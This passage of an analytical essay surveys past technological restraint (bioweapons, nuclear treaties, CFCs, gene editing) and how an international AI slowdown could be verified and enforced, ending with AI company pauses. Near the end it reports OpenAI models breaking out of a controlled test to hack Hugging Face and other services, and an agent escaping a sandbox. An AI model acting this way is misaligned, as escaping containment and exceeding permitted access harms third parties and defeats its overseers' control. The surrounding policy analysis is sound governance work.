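Restraint can also fail in a small field where nearly everyone knows everyone else. In early 1939, the physicist Leó Szilárd asked colleagues in several countries to keep their results on nuclear fission secret so that Germany could not use them to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, an example of the unilateralist's curse, and the effort collapsed and was not revived until the following year. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* includes both Szilárd's efforts and Asilomar, and found only six cases of private self-governance that seemed at all similar to AI development.

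### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

As a precedent for relinquishment, Joy cites the United States, which ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned weapons research and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

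A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes 40 to 50 research and production sites across several ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war seemed likely. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when the director of one of the institutes defected to Britain. Mikhail Gorbachev still denied that the programme existed, although British and American officials raised it with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times. Russia admitted it in 1992.

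Competitive pressure is a poor explanation for this breach, since the Soviet Union's main rival had just ended its own programme. Soviet leaders may not have believed that, and a double agent working for the United States had fed them false reports that the American programme continued. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that these reports made no difference to the decision. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) partly attributes the breach to scientists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and biologists stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to get the government to fund it. An agreement can therefore fail because of a lobby inside one country, even when that country's rivals comply.

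The convention has had some value. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) counts 188 member states and reports no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. Imperiale and Casadevall credit the treaty, but armies have other reasons to avoid germs, which act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. Some states may still be cheating. In 2025, the US State Department assessed that North Korea had an offensive programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department also had concerns about Russia, China and Iran.

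Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still discussing how to check compliance. After their August 2026 session, they had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a 2027 conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

### Nuclear weapons

To prevent hidden weapons work, the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. A country would break the rules just by having its own plant for any of these stages, so inspectors would not have to work out whether the plant was meant for electricity or bombs.

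The plan failed mainly over who would go first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of controls was working, and no country could veto punishment for a breach. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and wanted to keep its veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own work while the United States still had the bomb, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check on other countries. This was Fearon's commitment problem. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

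Later efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading went much better than people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

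Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, but may have civilian nuclear power. Bomb fuel is difficult to make, which makes it easier to limit the spread of these weapons. Many countries also had a substitute for a bomb of their own. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had the military protection of the United States, and gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure.

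All this slowed the spread of a weapon that some countries already had. None of the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers has given up its weapons. Having only nine nuclear states may count as a success if each additional one adds to the danger, but limiting superintelligence to nine builders would fail if a single system could end human control.

The nuclear powers have also limited their own arsenals. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. New START, a 2010 treaty, held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* notes that the two countries extended it in 2021 until 2026. Inspections had stopped by the treaty's last years, and Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports that American analysts had lost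 essential data on Russian forces. New START expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the two largest arsenals, more than half a century after the first were set.

Efforts to restrain autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision, are at a much earlier stage. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. They gave experts two years to write a text and left open whether it would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Armies kept developing these weapons during those 13 years, so any rules will have to restrict weapons they already value.

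### CFCs and the samurai's guns

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful agreement of this kind. Refrigerators and spray cans relied on CFCs, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined, and the world has now phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol controls. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

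Giving up CFCs required only a modest sacrifice. Chemical companies could make substitutes, which DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell. The US government estimated that the country would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, because protecting the ozone layer would prevent skin cancer. So the United States, at least, had no collective action problem to overcome.

Scientists could also detect violations of the CFC ban by sampling the air, without needing permission to enter a factory. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell sharply. A foreign government could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

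Japan's supposed abandonment of guns looks like a more impressive sacrifice. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin wrote that Japanese armies adopted firearms from the Portuguese in the 1540s, made them in huge numbers, and then went back to the sword for over two centuries. Maas lists this as a 250-year ban on firearms.

Historians have doubted much of the story. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and David Howell, a historian of Japan, has described how farmers used them to protect their crops from wild animals. Gunmaking did decline, but the civil wars had ended by 1615, so there was less need for guns. The shogun, Japan's military ruler, also controlled the gunsmiths, and his rivals could not easily start an arms race. Japan limited guns under a single authority, during a long peace, when the sea kept most foreigners away. When American warships arrived in 1853,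 Japanese lords hurried to buy modern weapons.

### Edited children and mirror-image bacteria

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice and none expressly allowed it. No one has confirmed another such birth.

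AI Impacts considers it notable that countries have, without explicitly coordinating, held back from altering human genes, even though such changes might make them more competitive. But countries have given up very little so far by holding back. Any national advantage would take decades to appear, as with human cloning, and scientists do not know how to edit complex traits such as intelligence safely. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can already avoid it by screening embryos.

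That may be changing. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, the start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryos could be edited safely. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. If they succeed, a country that allows the procedure could attract patients from countries that forbid it, which would be the first serious commercial test of the moratorium.

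Restraint on mirror-image bacteria began before anyone could make them. Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Kate Adamala and colleagues warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, so it could spread widely and infect people, animals and plants. They urged scientists not to create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Adamala and some of her colleagues had previously been working towards making one.

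This is close to the most favourable case for restraint. Creating such a bacterium would probably take at least a decade and a great deal of money. It would endanger whoever made it, and no one has shown that it would be very valuable. In terms of the earlier race models, anyone who accepts the warning would expect to lose by racing, even if no one else raced.

Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and Adamala and colleagues would let that research continue. But each useful advance could supply another part of a mirror-image cell, making the last step easier for someone who ignores the warning against building one. AI has a worse version of this problem, since companies already earn billions from the systems that may lead to superintelligence.

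### Counting what nobody built

A few famous cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds, so researchers have tried to collect others. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which studies cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harm to others.

The project has studied three cases in detail. The first is nuclear power, which many countries restrict. The second is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which might have delivered COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner. The third is cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that this could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has nevertheless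 prevented even small experiments.

These sums are some evidence that norms can hold back very large economic forces, but AI Impacts questions how much of the value would have gone to those who held back. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives without necessarily earning its manufacturer much more, and the main benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air for everyone. Forgoing a trillion dollars is much easier when most of it would go to other people, and an AI company can expect to keep far more of the value of its systems.

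AI Impacts also describes how suddenly a norm can weaken. For decades, climate scientists treated research on cooling the planet as taboo. In 2006, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

Maas describes a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need much more investigation. They include an early Soviet version of the internet and the "death dust" radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned. He thinks such lists probably miss many cases because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned project could never have worked, when its sponsors gave it up because of the risk.

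The opposite error is to count a bad investment as restraint. Maas himself notes that nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave the cars limited range. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible cases not yet investigated.

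Even if only a quarter of Maas's candidates turned out to be cases in which someone gave up a real advantage because of the danger, that would leave 40, enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful. The success rate of restraint would still be unknown, because nobody has made a matching list of the tempting but dangerous technologies that people did build.

Many of the confirmed cases are also delays. According to AI Impacts, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s, when trials resumed. Delays can even happen without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

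A delay can also prolong itself. Builders usually learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them, so when regulation and protest reduced the number of new reactors after about 1970, nuclear power stopped getting cheaper and attracted fewer buyers. AI Impacts is unsure how far this would apply to AI. A developer forbidden to sell its best system could still use it in its own research, so a limit on sales might slow progress much less than a limit on computing power.

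### Which of these features AI has

The cases are few and varied, so any list of what makes restraint work is tentative. Restraint seems to have lasted longest where people gave up little and had a substitute. It has held better when cheating was easy to see, as the contrast between CFCs and biological weapons suggests. Having few actors able to develop the technology also helps, though the Baruch Plan failed despite this. Restraint was easier to start before a technology had customers.

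By these standards, AI would be hard to hold back, partly because the advantage it offers could be enormous. Maas found that states and companies were more likely to give up technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, or that a single institution controlled. But companies can sell each better AI system, and no single institution controls AI. Specialised tools could replace more general systems in some jobs, such as designing drugs, but they would be a poor substitute in a race to automate research itself.

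The people deciding whether to hold back AI would also have different incentives from those who have held back medicines and reactors. AI Impacts points out that a safety regulator gets the blame for approving something harmful but little credit for approving something good, so it tends to be cautious. A government that fears losing an AI race would have a strong reason to overrule such a regulator.

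AI shares some features with nuclear weapons, the hard case in which restraint has worked best. It has few leading developers, and they depend on scarce chips much as bomb-makers depend on enriched uranium or plutonium. But an inspector who finds an enrichment plant learns a good deal about what it can produce, and would learn much less from finding a data centre.

These cases therefore make a delay look more feasible than a permanent ban. A pause of several months among a few developers would resemble the one in 1974, though with far more money at stake and less trust between the parties. Giving up superintelligence for good would mean forgoing what may be a decisive advantage with no real substitute, and in none of these cases did rivals do that without a common ruler. The nearest attempt was the Baruch Plan of 1946, when the United States already had the bomb. A ban on superintelligence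 would not require any country to disarm first, because no country has one yet.

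## Whether an agreement on AI could be checked and enforced

Unlike CFCs, AI training leaves no trace in the air, so rivals who agreed to hold back would need other ways to check on each other, and some way to respond to a breach. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that governments probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms will improve rapidly and that developers can spread training runs over many sites at little cost.

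### What inspectors could see

Inspectors could start with chips, since training a frontier AI system takes thousands of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these plants could count new chips and track them to registered data centres. They would also need access to China's own growing chip industry.

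Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Data centres with more than 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure whether the services could find those with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult.

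A satellite can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what its chips are calculating. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Inspectors would have to go inside or install equipment there to tell which. With the methods of 2025, chips need to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. Limiting the speed of the connections between chips could therefore prevent large training runs while letting a company keep serving its customers. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could require the owner to switch them off, which is easier to confirm.

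The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible model for overseeing AI.

### What they would struggle to see

A better algorithm can be a few pages of code or an idea in someone's head. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Colleagues may also notice things that cameras miss, which is one argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies. But a few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

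Copied models would also make an agreement harder to check and enforce. A finished model is a set of files, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a piece of data. Developers have also released many models for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall them.

Small distributed training runs seem less worrying for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale and used specialised AI chips. It also cites Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, which estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many for a government to use in secret.

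The use of existing models has become a bigger problem since 2025. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the AI systems of August 2025 did not seem able to help much in building superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so inspectors would have to tell whether a model was writing a customer's software or improving its successor. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive checks and might become impossible. They judged that their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but that may no longer be true.

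### The terms of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their plan includes a full draft treaty, which measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, with a few possible exceptions such as medical technology |
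| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Other training above 10²² operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
| Research on more capable general AI or more efficient AI chips | Monitored or forbidden |

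The draft treaty's upper limit on training is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times as many operations. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years to reach the limit, so the rules would affect few hobbyists. Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. The treaty would have no end date, but its members could lift the restrictions once researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

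The draft aims for every country to join, but the United States and China would be in charge, as the first members of an executive council that could act only by consensus. Members could keep their chips, under supervision, while other countries would generally be unable to buy any. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. North Korea is a discouraging precedent, because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

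A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Inspections would therefore be weakest in the two countries that matter most, although a refusal would look suspicious and each country would still have its own intelligence services.

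### How better algorithms erode a limit

As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. If the amount they need today is C and it falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years they need:

C / rᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the same ability would need about 1/81 of the computing power after four years.

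Progress may be faster now that AI does more of the research, but a ban on such research might slow it. The table shows what would happen to a project that needs 100,000 chips today if its training time stayed the same and chips did not improve. The rates of 1.5 and 9 are only for illustration.

| Years from now | Chips needed if r is 1.5 | If r is 3 | If r is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
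| 2 | 44,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 15 |
| 6 | 8,800 | 140 | Less than 1 |

When r is 3, a project that is hard to hide today needs only about 1,200 chips four years later, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a cluster that small. When r is 1.5, the project is still large enough to find after four years, and perhaps after six. A limit on computing power can therefore work for much longer if countries also restrict research, but inspectors would find the research restrictions the hardest part of the treaty to check.

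Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Inspectors could respond by lowering the limits, but not for long. If they divided the 16-chip threshold by three each year, it would fall below one chip after three years. The rules would then start to cover powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor these, and consider it morally undesirable to try. Such monitoring would also make a tyranny easier to run.

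### Plan A

In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict in *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI advances rapidly in the early 2030s, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Progress then pauses in the middle of the decade, when models reach the level of human geniuses, so that researchers can work on making them safe.

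Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it was doing so. They report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Plan A assumes the verification technology would take one or two years to develop, while Harack and colleagues expect it to take a few years of serious effort. Plan A also assumes the world has about ten years before computing power that nobody can track becomes a serious problem.

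Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, but if there were ten million chips, 150,000 would still be untracked. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, not their share of the total. That number matters more under their own treaty, because the permitted projects would stop advancing and a secret one could slowly overtake them. A secret project would probably fall behind under Plan A, since the open projects would keep advancing with nearly all the world's chips. However, algorithms would also keep improving under Plan A, making every hidden chip more useful. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects.

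Plan A might also succeed as arms control and still leave people overtaken in the economy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Most people would then depend on income from something other than their labour, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The draft treaty would do more to prevent this because it would stop general AI from improving, but it too would leave existing systems in use.

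In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A avoids the hardest part of the bargain, which is deciding who should be ahead. The plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman is right that inspectors cannot settle this question. But verification could still make more bargains possible, since neither government can safely accept even generous terms if it cannot tell whether the other is keeping them.

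### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states usually fail to limit weapons because inspections thorough enough to reveal a state's cheating may also expose secrets the state needs to keep for its security.

Suppose a country needs to visit ten of its rival's bases to be confident that the rival is not hiding missiles, but could learn enough from six visits to plan a surprise attack. Enough visits to satisfy the inspecting country would endanger its rival, so the two cannot agree on a number, even if both would rather have fewer missiles. If three visits gave the inspecting country the same confidence, a deal would be possible.

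Inspections that check whether a country is complying with an agreement can also expose its secrets. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks formal verification partly because inspectors might learn biotechnology companies' trade secrets. The trade-off between verification and secrecy disappears if a rival's spies already know everything an inspection would reveal, or if the inspection reveals only whether the country is complying.

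AI might come close to the second case, because computers can check data without showing it to anyone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published Harack and colleagues' report, says that an ideal system would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Harack and colleagues describe how this might work:

1. Equipment in a company's data centre produces a short code from the data it handles, including the software and the model. The code does not reveal the data, but can later show whether someone has changed it.
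2. The rival governments jointly build and guard a neutral data centre.
3. The company sends its data there in encrypted form. The neutral computers confirm that it matches the codes, then test whether it complies with the agreement.
4. The inspectors receive only the result.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these codes. Governments could instead add new devices to the network that connects the chips, and these devices might take only months to develop. Building new features into the chips themselves would take several years, and it would be hard to prove that the features had no hidden purpose. Each side would also have reason to examine all the equipment and code very closely, because the Underhanded C Contest showed that malicious code can be written to look innocent.

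This system would work only in data centres that the inspectors knew about. A country can show what happens inside a declared building, but cannot easily prove that it has no others. It can offer some reassurance by accounting for as many chips as possible, since the number left unaccounted for sets a rough limit on the size of any secret project. Military sites would be the hardest to inspect. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work. Coe and Vaynman's problem may therefore be avoidable in commercial data centres, but much less so in military ones.

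### A test that would settle more than another study

Governments could test how well verification works before relying on it. The United States and China might each offer a working data centre for a trial. The hosts would run both permitted and forbidden jobs, and the other country's inspectors would try to identify the forbidden ones without knowing how many there were. If the inspectors caught all 30 forbidden jobs in a trial, we could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 10% of similar jobs. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

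The trial should also count false alarms and measure how much the inspectors learned. A separate team could try to work out the host's secrets from everything the inspectors had seen. If the team succeeded, the system would have failed, even if the inspectors had caught every breach.

Undeclared data centres need a different test. Each country could set up several clusters of different sizes on its own territory and let the other's investigators look for them, to see whether they can find every cluster large enough to be dangerous. If they can reliably find 1,000 chips and a dangerous project needs 10,000, the agreement has a tenfold margin. But if technical progress cut the number of chips needed by a factor of three each year, that margin would disappear in about two years, so countries would have to repeat the test.

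### Trade measures and chip controls

Under the draft treaty, a country caught in a breach would first face closer monitoring and have to surrender chips, then face trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. These measures could work against a small country that imports its chips. They would be much less effective against China, which makes some of its own, or the United States, which could hurt any country that imposed sanctions on it. Both could also veto a council ruling against themselves.

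Trade measures also take time to work, because a country that can no longer buy chips can still use the ones it has. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's upper limit on training in about three hours, and could complete a training run a hundred times larger than that limit in about 12 days. Building a superintelligence would probably take much longer, but sanctions could still take effect too late if a government expelled the inspectors and began training in a large data centre.

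Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give other countries more warning, since rebuilding might take a decade or more, but it would also eliminate the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues mention a less drastic option: the United States and China could install switches that let either permanently disable the other's clusters. This would work quickly, but each country would have to trust the other not to use the switches in an unrelated crisis, when much of its own economy might depend on those chips.

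### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Knowing this, no state should expect to win by racing.

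The draft treaty includes a similar threat as a last resort. Its members could use cyberattacks or military force to stop someone from building superintelligence, and would promise not to retaliate when others did so within the rules. Both kinds of attack have been used against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States have them, and it is hard to believe that either would keep a promise not to retaliate after foreign missiles had hit one of its data centres.

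Sabotage is also dangerous when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is secretly building superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it was and 5% of the time if it was not. Each year there would be a 1.8% chance of a correct alarm and a 4.9% chance of a false one, so about 73% of alarms would be false. A government that responded to every alarm with sabotage would usually be targeting a rival that had kept to the agreement.

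AI makes such mistakes more likely because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often unreliable. They add that the victim of a secret cyberattack could enter a confrontation overconfident, not knowing that its systems no longer work. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to use force in a crisis.

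The threat of sabotage also conflicts with inspection. The draft treaty gathers chips into known places partly to make them easier to disable. This gives a government good reason to hide its most important data centres, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could monitor chips in movable containers without knowing the containers' exact locations. That might reassure a military, but it would also protect the chips from sabotage if the government later broke the agreement.

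Inspections could make the threat of sabotage less dangerous by correcting false alarms. In the same example, suppose a challenge inspection clears an innocent country 95% of the time and always confirms a real breach. If a country fails an inspection after an alarm, the chance that it is cheating rises from about 27% to 88%. For this to work, the United States and China would have to give up their power to block inspections of their own sites. A channel between the two governments for reporting incidents could also help, since an innocent country could explain itself before anyone decided to attack.

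## What happened when AI companies and governments tried to slow down

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies promised to stop under certain conditions, paused some of their own work, and asked governments to slow them all down together. Those years are a small test of the rival views about restraint because each view leads us to expect something different, although the people who hold these views mostly did not make dated predictions.

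| View | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Competition will decide | Companies weaken any promise that could cost them their position, and give up only what they can spare |
| Rivals can agree to hold back | When one company takes a costly step, others match it, especially once they can check on each other |
| Only an authority can hold them back | Companies ask governments to bind them all, and voluntary promises change little |
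| Restraint is the wrong aim | Companies fix dangerous faults because customers demand it, and any that slow down further lose ground to less careful rivals |

### Promises to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk signed, and four months later announced his own AI company, xAI.

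Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, a pause becomes more useful as AI becomes more capable, but also more expensive, because there is more money to lose.

Some companies made conditional promises instead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if it lacked the safeguards those models required. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not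 help anyone. OpenAI's safety framework, which predates that change, also allows adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI.

These revisions are what we would expect if competition decides the outcome. Conditional promises can still support cooperation, as in game-theory models where rivals hold back until someone cheats. But that works only if each company can see what the others are doing, and outsiders had little access to the companies' training.

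### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). At about the same time, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have a critical level of hacking ability.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring its models much more closely, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In September, it again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated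 environment for running AI. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI must have had some slack to be able to pause, but it did not slow its research as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, by OpenAI's own figures, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, around the time of the pause.

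Semafor offers a commercial explanation: "Safety is the product." OpenAI would not last long with unreliable products, so it had to stop and fix them. Sacks relies on this market discipline, and where it works there is no collective action problem to solve. However, it gives a company a reason to fix only the faults that would cost it money. An obedient system that replaced half of a customer's staff would sell very well, and a dangerous system might too if nobody had noticed its faults yet.

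OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment (making AI behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the companies had shared safety standards, but he did not think that companies pausing by themselves would be enough. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that greatly accelerating such research might not be the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

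Pachocki was describing a collective action problem that he is part of. He also gave a reason to continue that does not depend on winning, saying that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. But he warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have signed. The signatories include Pachocki, Kaplan, Amodei and the chief scientists of Google DeepMind and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

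The signatories asked only for the option to slow down, so people could sign even if they disagreed about whether to use it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge matters if the race is a stag hunt, in which reassurance that others will cooperate can be enough to make each side cooperate. After July, no leading developer could assume that its rivals' senior scientists were all eager to race.

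In a prisoner's dilemma, the same knowledge would not change anyone's decision. In a comment on the statement, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories did not offer to stop, although some of them run the research at the companies concerned.

### Amodei's three steps

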